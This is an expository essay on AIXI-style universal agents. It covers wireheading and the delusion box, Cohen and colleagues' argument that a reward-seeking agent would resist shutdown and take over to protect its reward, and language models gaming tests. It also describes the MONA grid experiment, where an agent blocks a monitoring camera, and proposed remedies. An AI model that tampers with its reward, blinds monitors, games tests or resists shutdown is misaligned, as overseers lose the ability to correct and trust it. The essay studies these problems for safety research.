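Much of the progress in modern language models has come from larger networks, more data and more computation, an approach sometimes called brute force. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the classic statement of why this works. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, and that general methods using more computation repeatedly overtook those programs. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep scaling with computation.

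Genewein and colleagues describe the argument for scaling similarly, but object that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. The argument is that if learning is a search through hypotheses and planning is a search through futures, then more computation means more search and therefore more intelligence. The gains come from searching more efficiently, for example with better priors or learned estimates of a position's value. They also write that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computation for linear improvements in intelligence.

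Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, so better predictions compress the text further. Solomonoff's method is the ideal compressor for data from any computable source. They therefore suggest viewing pretraining as a bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. On this view, adding planning to the predictor would follow AIXI's recipe.

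In its weak form, this reading is easy to accept but proves little. Context tree weighting also compresses text and improves with greater depth, yet nobody expects it to become a strong AI. The stronger claim is that larger networks will keep getting better at predicting sources unlike their training data. Solomonoff's error bound covers every computable source, but a network that predicts internet text well has no such guarantee for other sources.

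A trained model also differs from an agent such as AIXI, which keeps learning throughout its life. Genewein and colleagues therefore argue that AIXI should be compared with a network's design and training method, not with the finished model. They list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the weaknesses of current models. They also note that watching others act is not always enough to learn how to make decisions, which is a problem for a system trained mainly on records of what people did. They acknowledge that their theoretical arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

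"Brute force" describes only part of the progress. By one estimate, each year hardware improvements multiply the available computation by about 1.5, growing investment multiplies it by another 2.5, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms account for roughly 45% of the total growth.

Even the part that comes from hardware and investment doesn't go toward exhaustive search, and people wrote most of the training data. The network learns about chess and grammar from this text, even if its designers don't program that knowledge in. Pretraining is therefore a poor example of brute force if the term means relying on computation instead of knowledge of the problem. The term fits better if it means only that the designers rely on scale instead of working out the solution themselves.

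The success of language models therefore gives little support to the idea that AIXItl would work on a larger computer, and the impossible amount of computation AIXItl needs is no reason to expect scaling to fail. A better test of what computation can do without human knowledge may come when suitable text runs short, which Genewein and colleagues expect later this decade. Models would then have to learn more from simulations and from their own attempts at problems. People would supply fewer of the answers but would still have to decide what counts as success.

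## AIXI when it can reach its own reward signal

Designers can define success for AIXI only through the numbers it receives as rewards, and AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. It takes the source of those numbers into account only to predict them.

Suppose AIXI controls the delivery robot from earlier, whose customers press a button when a parcel arrives. There are 100 cycles left, and each delivery takes ten. Delivering parcels until the end earns 10. The robot could instead spend 20 cycles opening its casing and connecting the button's wire to a battery, which would give a reward of 1 in each of the other 80 cycles. If AIXI knows enough about wiring to predict both results, it will choose the battery. Knowing exactly what its designers wanted would help it predict their reactions, but would not make the deliveries worth more than 10.

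Researchers call this wireheading, a name that recalls experiments with electrodes in animals' brains. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* cites one such experiment, in which James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. AIXI has become a standard example of the same problem in machines. Yudkowsky (2015) lists seizing control of a reward signal among the things AIXI illustrates. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, he had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel whatever its users tried to teach it.

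### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

Hutter raised the problem in 2003, in a short passage about robots. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating its human teachers or by threatening them. He considered this a general social problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback, but Hutter expected that it would probably resist, since hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

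This argument's weak point is that AIXI values survival only as a means to reward. Hutter explains in the same passage that a robot will maintain itself because a malfunction would lower its reward. The goal of survival can therefore deter AIXI from hacking its reward signal only if hacking would reduce its total reward.

Suppose 100 cycles remain, honest work gives a reward of 0.6 per cycle, and a hacked signal gives 1. If the robot's owners would notice the hack and switch the robot off after ten cycles, hacking earns 10 and working earns 60, so AIXI does the honest work. Now suppose the robot has a probability *p* of preventing the owners from switching it off. Hacking then earns 10 + 90*p* on average, which exceeds 60 once *p* is above about 56%. On these figures, Hutter's expectation holds only while *p* is below that level. It would also be hard to tell beforehand whether a robot would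 hack its signal once it could defend itself, because until then it does the same honest work as a robot with no interest in hacking.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem more formally by imagining a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the incoming observation, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. Nobody tells the agent about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

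They compared four agents patterned on AIXI, which differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. To calculate when it will do this, Ring and Orseau give honest behaviour every advantage. They assume that an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets nothing, and that an agent that behaves honestly in a world without a box gets the maximum. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and *r* the expected reward of leaving an existing box alone. The agent will use the box at the latest when

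P > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If honest behaviour earns a reward *r* of 0.5, the agent needs to be only slightly more than two-thirds sure. Even if *r* is 0.9, it needs to be only about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent has a utility function that gives 1 when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is to see a finished tower, which takes ten steps to build, and the box has probability P of producing the same images in three. Building then has a value of 1/1,024 and the box has an expected value of P/8, so the agent prefers the box if P exceeds 1/128. A utility function that scores only what the agent observes therefore doesn't prevent it from choosing the box.

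The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. The real world is complicated, so the agent will keep making wrong predictions for a long time. It can avoid these errors by programming the box to show a blank screen forever.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to reach the history that was least probable beforehand, which normally means ruling out as many environments as it can. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, all with a delusion box, that differ only in what is behind a door. Opening the door lets the agent rule out three of them. Programming the box to show a picture of an open door rules out none, because the agent knows where the picture came from. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the ideal version of this agent will not consistently use the box, and conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial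 general intelligence.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard objects that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised goal. Most people who build an agent want it to do something other than collect information. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that the result depends on the box being unable to produce random observations. If the box could toss coins, each toss would halve the probability of the agent's history. Two tosses would score as well as opening the door in the example above, and a thousand would score far better, even though the agent would have learned nothing about the world.

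The argument about reward-seeking agents also has a gap, because it assumes that P is high enough. AIXI eventually stops exploring, and with a dogmatic prior it may never try the box. But an agent can predict what a device will do without using it, just as AIXI can learn about falling anvils by watching them land on other machines. A prior that happens to keep AIXI from trying the box could just as easily keep it from doing useful work.

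### Agents that can lose their own code

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. The code is stored in the world, but an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. Because the agent can now lose its original code, this setup directly tests Hutter's expectation.

Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to report a reward of 0. The box changes only the reward, so the original agent can still observe its surroundings. It does best by setting the reward to 1 and keeping its code intact, which gives it 1 as long as its code survives and 0 afterwards. An agent whose only goal was to preserve its code would have the same utilities, so they conclude that the two agents would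 behave identically.

Hutter was therefore right that such an agent would look after its survival. The agent also hacks its reward signal, which doesn't conflict with survival here because the hacked signal gives it a reason to protect itself.

The comparison with drugs fails for a similar reason. Ring and Orseau note that a reward-seeking agent, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like drug users, because they have to replace their observations and so can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent keeps investigating the real world, but a little more timidly, because it also has to survive: it can't investigate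 anything after losing its code.

### A camera pointed at a perfect measurement

The delusion box is an abstraction, and the argument built on it assumes that the agent believes in it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to show how an agent might arrive at the same behaviour in a more ordinary situation. Lead author Michael Cohen explains their argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

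Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, so the designers have no trouble measuring what they want. They point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can then explain its past rewards in at least two ways. Cohen calls them the distal and the proximal model:

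- Distal: the reward equals the number on the box.
- Proximal: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Both models fit all the data as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. An agent certain of the distal model would try to make the world better, since nothing else would raise its reward, but an agent that believed the proximal model could hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

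The agent can also use the sheet of paper to run an experiment. If the box displays 0.7 and the agent holds up a sheet with 0.2 on it, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.7 and the proximal model predicts 0.2. The agent receives 0.2, which refutes the distal model. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that any observation meant to tell an agent about its goal leaves open whether the goal is the message itself or what the message refers to. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can refute this.

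Six assumptions lead from here to an agent that takes control of its reward:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what earns points.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it tests a hypothesis when the information is worth the cost. Cohen expects this of normal progress in reinforcement learning, though he has deliberately designed an agent that violates it.
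3. It doesn't consider the distal model vastly more likely from the start. This assumption would fail for a chess program, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a model of the Earth that includes a computer on which the game is running.
4. Experiments are cheap. This would fail for a myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards.
5. The agent has so many ways to affect the world that some course of action would give it secure control of its reward.
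6. It can beat less capable opponents at any game that it is possible to win. Its opponents here are the people who want to stop it.

The second, third and fourth assumptions depend on one another, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose honest behaviour earns 0.7 per step, the agent forgoes one step's reward to run the experiment, and control of the camera would raise the reward to 1 per step. If the agent considers the distal model 100 times as likely as the proximal one and has a million steps left, the expected gain from the experiment is about 0.3 × 1,000,000 ÷ 101, or roughly 3,000. With only five steps left, it is about 0.01. With a million steps left but odds of a billion to one in favour of the distal model, it is 0.0003. The agent runs the experiment only in the first case, because only there does the expected gain exceed the 0.7 it gives up.

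AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition, because it considers every computable hypothesis and its formula accounts for the value of information. Whether it meets the third depends on program lengths. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a difference of about seven bits, and odds of a billion to one to about 30. A program that already simulates the box, the camera and the cable may need few extra bits to read the reward from one place instead of another. Cohen makes a similar point about any agent that has to model its surroundings in detail. The fourth assumption depends on the horizon the designer chooses, and the last two depend on what AIXI's actions can reach. If it could only move chess pieces, it might be unable to reach the camera.

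### Why the argument ends in a takeover

In Cohen's argument, the danger comes from what the agent would do to stop anyone from taking away the sheet of paper it holds up. Even if it were almost certain to receive the maximum reward for the next million years, reducing the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million would raise its expected total reward. It could always use more energy for this, for instance to guard against comets, while people need energy to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives this competition for resources as the central conclusion. Cohen and Hutter wrote in an article reprinted by The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

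The podcast's hosts objected, among other things, that a machine able to take over the world could more easily change the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that it would have to do both, because people might shut down a machine that had only changed its memory, and a takeover would protect the altered cell.

Another suggestion was to hold up numbers on sheets of paper during training and tell the agent that these don't count. Suppose the designers press a button to mark such cases. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the button", which again fits all the data. This version is slightly more complex, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether many such complications could make the agent dismiss the proximal model. For AIXI, each extra bit in the model's description would halve its weight.

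The hosts also asked whether other AI systems could keep the agent in check. Cohen doubts it, because if those systems also seek reward, the strongest agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. His argument is a good reason not to use systems of the same design as guards, but it doesn't apply to systems that don't seek reward.

The fifth and sixth assumptions seem the least certain. One of the hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard. He also doubts that a weaker agent would attempt something smaller, because people would turn it off. So by this argument, an agent that can't take over would behave well, even if it would prefer to control its reward. Cohen thinks agents advanced enough for the argument to apply could plausibly be 80 years away,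 though he doesn't consider this particularly likely.

### Remedies, and what they give up

Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches and have concerns about each of them:

- Myopia: the agent considers only its next few rewards.
- Imitation learning: the agent copies what a person would do instead of maximising anything.
- Quantilization: the agent picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might take.
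- Risk aversion: the agent avoids actions that might turn out very badly.
- Inverse reinforcement learning: the agent infers what people want from how they behave.

The first two give up much of what makes a universal agent attractive. A myopic robot can't plan a long project, and one that copies people has no obvious way to become much better than they are.

Quantilization limits the danger but doesn't remove it. If one in a million of the plans that a person might come up with would seize the reward signal, and all of these are among the best 1%, the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 63%. With inverse reinforcement learning, the agent still has to infer what people want from their observed behaviour, so it might learn to influence that behaviour.

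Tom Everitt, Hutter and others look instead at how an agent evaluates its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward, from tampering with the rule's input. A delivery robot could change the rule from "1 per parcel" to "100 per cycle", or leave the rule alone and hold a photograph of parcels in front of the camera that counts them.

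Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose current-RF (reward function) optimization to prevent the first kind of tampering. The agent scores the results of every plan with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Suppose the robot can deliver five parcels, or deliver none and rewrite its reward function to give itself a reward of 100. An ordinary reward maximiser compares 5 with 100 and rewrites the function. An agent that uses current-RF optimization scores both plans with the present function, compares 5 with 0, and delivers the parcels.

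The principle alone doesn't prevent the second kind of tampering, because the photograph would also fool the present rule. It may also give the agent a reason to stop its designers from correcting a mistake in the rule, since a corrected rule would lead it to plans that score badly under the present one.

AIXI can't follow this principle because it receives its rewards already calculated and has no rule that it could apply to its plans. A designer would first have to replace the reward with a utility function inside the agent. Hibbard proposes defining this function in terms of the agent's model of the world.

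### Turner's objection

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner published "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", an essay that challenges an inference many people make without noticing, that a system will want reward because developers train it with rewards.

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a training program uses the reward to adjust a neural network, strengthening whatever led to well-rewarded actions. The network needn't receive the reward as an input or represent it in any way. A host of Hear This Idea compared this to breeding dogs. Someone gives ten dogs from a litter a task and breeds from the one that does best. The dogs don't need to know that they are competing or care about winning.

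Suppose developers train a network to control the delivery robot. Training strengthens the steps that lead to deliveries, such as finding the right address. If the robot never connects its wire to a battery during training, training doesn't strengthen that behaviour. The finished system may want to deliver parcels, or it may just have a set of useful habits. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced people who like sweet things.

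This objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which has no separate training stage in which rewards shape its habits. It compares possible futures by the reward it predicts in each, so it can choose to connect the battery without ever having tried it. The same is true of planners built on AIXI's formula. MC-AIXI-CTW would connect the battery if its context trees could predict the result, though they are probably too simple for that.

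Cohen defends his argument about trained systems with two replies. First, the agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another can't know in advance what each game requires, so it has to treat the score on the screen as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that score. Second, a system is unlikely to become much better than any person at maximising reward without trying to.

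The first reply seems strong for systems that have to discover new goals while they are in use, which would include most universal agents, but weaker for a network that always does the same job. The second partly assumes what Turner disputes. A system can earn a lot of reward in training because it wants to deliver parcels, and training alone doesn't determine what it will do when it first gets the chance to take the reward without delivering any. Turner's argument therefore shows that a trained system needn't seek reward, but it leaves open the possibility that training could produce one that does.

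### Cheating on a test and seizing the signal

An agent can also earn undeserved reward without touching the signal. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The designers want it to explore, but it soon learns that driving in circles earns just as much reward. Its sensors work and the reward is genuine, so the fault lies in the scoring rule. A better rule, such as one that rewards reaching new places, would stop the circling, but it wouldn't help with a robot that had connected its reward wire to a battery, because the rule would no longer determine the reward.

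Current AI systems also exploit scoring rules. For example, language models sometimes write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, such as by returning the answers the tests expect.

A model that cheats on a test is weaker evidence about wireheading, because it is exploiting the way someone checks its work and can do this without any interest in a reward signal. The cheating alone doesn't show whether training strengthened whatever got past the checks, as we would expect from Turner's account, or whether the model is trying to get a high score for its own sake, as Cohen's account suggests.

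An experiment in *MONA* (2025) comes closer to tampering with a sensor, although it uses a toy world, typically a four-by-four grid. An agent receives 1 for every box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push in the others, and then push in the blocking box. With two boxes, the intended behaviour earns 1 and blocking the camera earns 2, before the small penalty for steps. The designers' score, which the agent never receives, subtracts a point for the second box, so blocking the camera scores 0.

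The agent disables a safeguard but doesn't fake the reward, since it does push both boxes into the hole. The experiment therefore combines a bad scoring rule with interference in the supervision meant to make up for it.

*MONA* proposes a form of myopia as the remedy. During training, each action earns credit only from its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of where it is likely to lead. In the grid world, the approval comes from a calculated plan that pushes in one box and stops. Moving a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward and isn't part of this plan, so the agent gets no credit for the extra reward that would follow later. The drawback is that the agent also gets no credit for a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise.

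AIXI could be made similarly short-sighted by giving it a horizon of one cycle and the overseer's approval as its reward. It would then have no reason to spend 20 cycles opening its casing, but if a single action could set the approval signal to its maximum, it would still take that action.

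## The diamond problem: giving a universal agent a goal about the world

With a utility function inside the agent, AIXI would have no reward signal to seize, but somebody would have to write that function. Yudkowsky proposed the test case of writing an agent that, given unlimited computation, makes as much diamond as possible. This avoids moral disagreements, such as what makes a life good, because diamond is just carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. An obvious first attempt keeps AIXI's hypotheses and planning but replaces the sum of rewards with a count of such atoms.

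### Finding carbon in an arbitrary program

This attempt fails at the counting. Suppose four of the programs in AIXI's mixture have predicted every camera image so far:

- One keeps a list of atoms and marks each carbon atom with the number 6.
- Another keeps a similar list but numbers the elements in the order in which it needed them, so 6 means iron.
- A third calculates the behaviour of quantum fields and has no list of atoms.
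- A fourth tracks nothing smaller than a pebble and uses rules of thumb for how stones look.

A rule that counts sixes with four neighbouring sixes works on the first program, counts iron in the second and finds nothing meaningful in the other two. The designer can't discard the programs where this rule fails, because they fit the data too and AIXI's formula averages over all of them. The agent needs a procedure that takes any program, determines whether it represents carbon, and locates the carbon if it does. With unlimited computation, the agent could run such a procedure, but somebody would have to specify it first.

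The designer could instead use the programs' output, which is the only thing they all share, and score the diamonds that appear in the camera images. An agent with this goal would achieve it just as well with pictures of diamonds as with real ones, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does with its delusion box.

### Translating a goal into a better model

A designer who writes the agent's first model by hand knows where the carbon is in it, but a capable agent will eventually find a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the problem this creates an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent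 switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything.

De Blanc suggests translating the goal. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states and looks for a translation φ from the new model's states to the old one's, along with a second translation in the opposite direction. Both can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to one old state with 50% probability and to another with 50%. To test a pair of translations, we start from a state of the new model, translate it, predict the result of an action in the old model, and translate the result back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc's program makes the same comparison in the other direction, compares the predicted sensor readings too, and looks for the pair with the smallest total error. The utility of a new state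 *s* is then

U_new(*s*) = Σ(*s*′) φ(*s*′ | *s*) × U_old(*s*′)

where *s*′ ranges over the old states.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it finds out there are five cells. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of de Blanc's program. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

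| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility, goal at the right end | Utility, goal in the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is less well preserved, because the new middle cell earns half the utility.

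De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. Computation isn't an obstacle in the diamond problem, which allows an unlimited amount, but the method also compares only how the two models behave, and this can leave it unable to identify the diamond. Suppose the old model includes a sealed box that contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, and nothing the agent can do or see depends on which. Swapping these two possibilities in the translation leaves the error unchanged, so the method can't determine which new state contains the diamond. Real diamonds do affect what an agent can observe, for example by scratching glass, but the translation may still be unreliable wherever such effects are faint.

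### Matching a description to a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions*, by Hibbard, proposes an agent that spends a training period learning a model of its environment, then calculates utility from the states of that model. Nobody has to write the first model by hand. Hibbard replaces AIXI's mixture with the single most probable program, which may involve chance, so the agent needs to find diamonds in only one program at a time.

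One of his two examples amounts to a lamp that stays on or off for four steps and then takes a random new setting. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted the lamp. It can be sure of three steps out of four and has to guess the other, so it averages 0.875. It could replace its view of the lamp with any picture, but it keeps watching because it would otherwise lose track of the real lamp and average only 0.5.

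Hibbard reasons that the agent needs accurate estimates of its surroundings to score well, and that these require undistorted observations. He notes an exception for environments that involve no chance, where an agent with an accurate model can predict the lamp without looking at it. He also acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof.

The designer of such an agent has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model of the world. Hibbard suggests descriptions made of text, images, sounds or tables of numbers, which the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. He expects this to work in the physical world because designers know a good deal about it. He compares it to how people first learn a model of the world and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

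But he assumes a matching algorithm without describing one, and the diamond problem can't be solved without it. A set of photographs might match diamonds, good imitations, or the part of the model that represents the camera's image. In the last case, the agent would again make pictures instead of diamonds. It also wouldn't correct the mistake on its own. Hibbard proves that an agent of this kind won't choose to change its utility function, provided that the environment can't read or rewrite its program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement.

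### Learning the goal from evidence

A designer who can't describe the goal might let the agent work it out. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the action

*a* = arg max(*a*) Σ(*h*) P₁(*h* | past, *a*) × Σ(*U*) P₂(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, P₁ is the probability of *h* given the past and the chosen action, and P₂ is the probability that *U* is the right utility function given *h*. LessWrong's *Value learning* describes the result as comparable to AIXI, but with utility functions weighted by their probabilities.

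Suppose an agent has ten days, makes one object a day, and considers it equally likely that its owner wants diamonds or glass beads. If it starts at once, it will make ten objects with an even chance that they are the right kind, so its expected utility is 5. If it spends the first day asking, it will make nine objects of the right kind, for a utility of 9. The agent will therefore ask without being told to. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves more generally that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility.

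An agent that has a reason to learn about its goal can also have a reason to influence the answer. Suppose the agent can make 100 glass beads a day but still only one diamond. If it asks its owner honestly, it will go on to make either 9 diamonds or 900 beads with equal probability, for an expected utility of 454.5. If it can pressure its owner into answering "beads", and P₂ treats any answer as proof, the expected utility is 900. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this problem and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

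The designer could write a P₂ that ignores answers given under pressure, but would then have to define pressure for every possible history. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, points out that the inner sum is just a number for each history, so the whole mixture is equivalent to a single utility function over histories. Specifying the right goal is therefore no easier for Dewey's agent than for one with a fixed goal, unless people find it easier to say what counts as evidence about diamonds than what diamonds are. They may well, since a jeweller can pick out diamonds without knowing any chemistry. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that it remains difficult to specify a learning process that doesn't cause other problems, and that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked."

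### Rewards as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to block this kind of manipulation without listing the forbidden actions. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function over states of the world. In their chess example, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The first, which has probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second, which has probability 1/3, assigns +1 to a loss.

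If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of +1, that report rules out the first utility function. Losing then appears to have been the agent's goal all along, so the plan has a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent with no further restriction values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

Their remedy uses two sets of beliefs. One predicts the reward the agent will receive, including the effect of any tampering. The other predicts the reward the agent's possible utility functions would give. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions match in every state the action could lead to. After a loss, the predicted reward from the utility functions is −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, but a rigged sensor always reports +1, so the rule excludes rigging the sensor. With an honest sensor, losing has a value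 of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

In a toy experiment with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor reported the highest possible reward. The restricted agent chose only among permitted states, and under most settings the sensor was accurate in all of these.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires that the two sets of beliefs agree wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter sketch how to arrange this using a few states in which the designer knows the sensor is accurate. Two such states were enough in their experiment, which had ten possible utility functions, but they have no robust method for larger problems. Their rule also doesn't identify diamonds in the agent's model. The utility functions apply to states of that model, so one of them must already count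 diamonds correctly before rewards can single it out. Everitt and Hutter list the problem of identifying the right things in the agent's ontology as open.

| Proposal | What receives a utility | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| de Blanc | States of a hand-written model | That model, its utilities and a rule for translating them |
| *Model-based Utility Functions* | Structures in a learned model | A description of the goal and an algorithm that matches it to the model |
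| *Learning What to Value* | Histories of actions and observations | A pool of utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them |
| Everitt and Hutter | States of the agent's model | Initial probabilities for utility functions that agree with honest rewards, and the rewards |

### What a history is worth when it ends

A utility function also has to cover histories that stop. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, and the halting problem makes it impossible to filter them all out. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, for example 0.9.

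Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no more percepts can take no more actions. They prove that dying in this sense has the same value to a reward maximiser as entering a state where every later reward is 0, without anyone having to program this value in.

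Giving death a value of 0 makes the agent's choice between living and dying depend on where zero falls on its reward scale. Suppose ten cycles remain and ordinary work earns 0.6 per cycle. Working is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so the agent works. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it lowers the total of every plan by the same amount. But dying at once avoids the deduction. Working is now worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

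Martin and colleagues prove this reversal for an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death. The same arithmetic applies to AIXI if it is sure enough that an action is fatal, but AIXI has trouble learning about such risks. Suppose every cycle carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI starts out giving equal probability to a 10% risk and to no risk. After surviving 20 cycles, it gives about 89% probability to no risk. Only its own death could correct this error, and it can't observe that. Martin and colleagues show that in the long run AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying falls to zero along the path it takes, however dangerous that path is. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

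They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, because an agent competent enough to be dangerous would also be able to destroy itself, and would want to. They add that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk too, since a robot, for instance, might choose an explosion as the quickest way to destroy itself.

A diamond maximiser has no natural default for histories that end, like the 0 for a reward maximiser. Suppose it could start an automatic factory that will produce a million diamonds but crush the agent's computer. The agent will start the factory if its utility function counts diamonds made after its history ends, but not if the function counts only those that exist at that point. The designer has to choose between these and build the choice into the score for every history that might end.

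### AIXI with other utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter work out the mathematics of this choice for an AIXI that maximises any suitable function of its history. Their main condition is continuity, which means that a long enough beginning of a history must determine its utility to within any chosen margin. They show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. A diamond maximiser that could always enlarge its factory before starting production might postpone production forever for the same reason.

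They interpret the missing probability in two ways. If it represents death, the designer assigns a utility to every history that ends. If it represents ignorance, the program has stopped making predictions, and the true history could continue in any way. For the second interpretation, they use the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

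The two readings can lead to opposite actions. In one of their environments, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action has a 50% chance of ending the history and otherwise gives 2. Each step counts half as much as the one before, starting at 1/2. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability represents death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so safety is better. If it represents ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so it looks better. The readings agree if all rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then worth 0, the same as death.

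The pessimistic average is also easier to compute in one respect. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, one can also approximate the best achievable value from below. This often fails under the death reading, for example when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter say that the property can help prove that AIXItl converges, depending on how strong its proof system is. They add that it doesn't directly improve on the earlier limit-computable approximations of AIXI. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, but they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

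Their theory accepts a very wide class of goals, as long as somebody can write each one as a function of actions and percepts. "The expected number of diamonds, given this history" could be such a function, but calculating it still requires a way to recognise diamonds in the programs that explain the history.

### No known program for a benevolent AI

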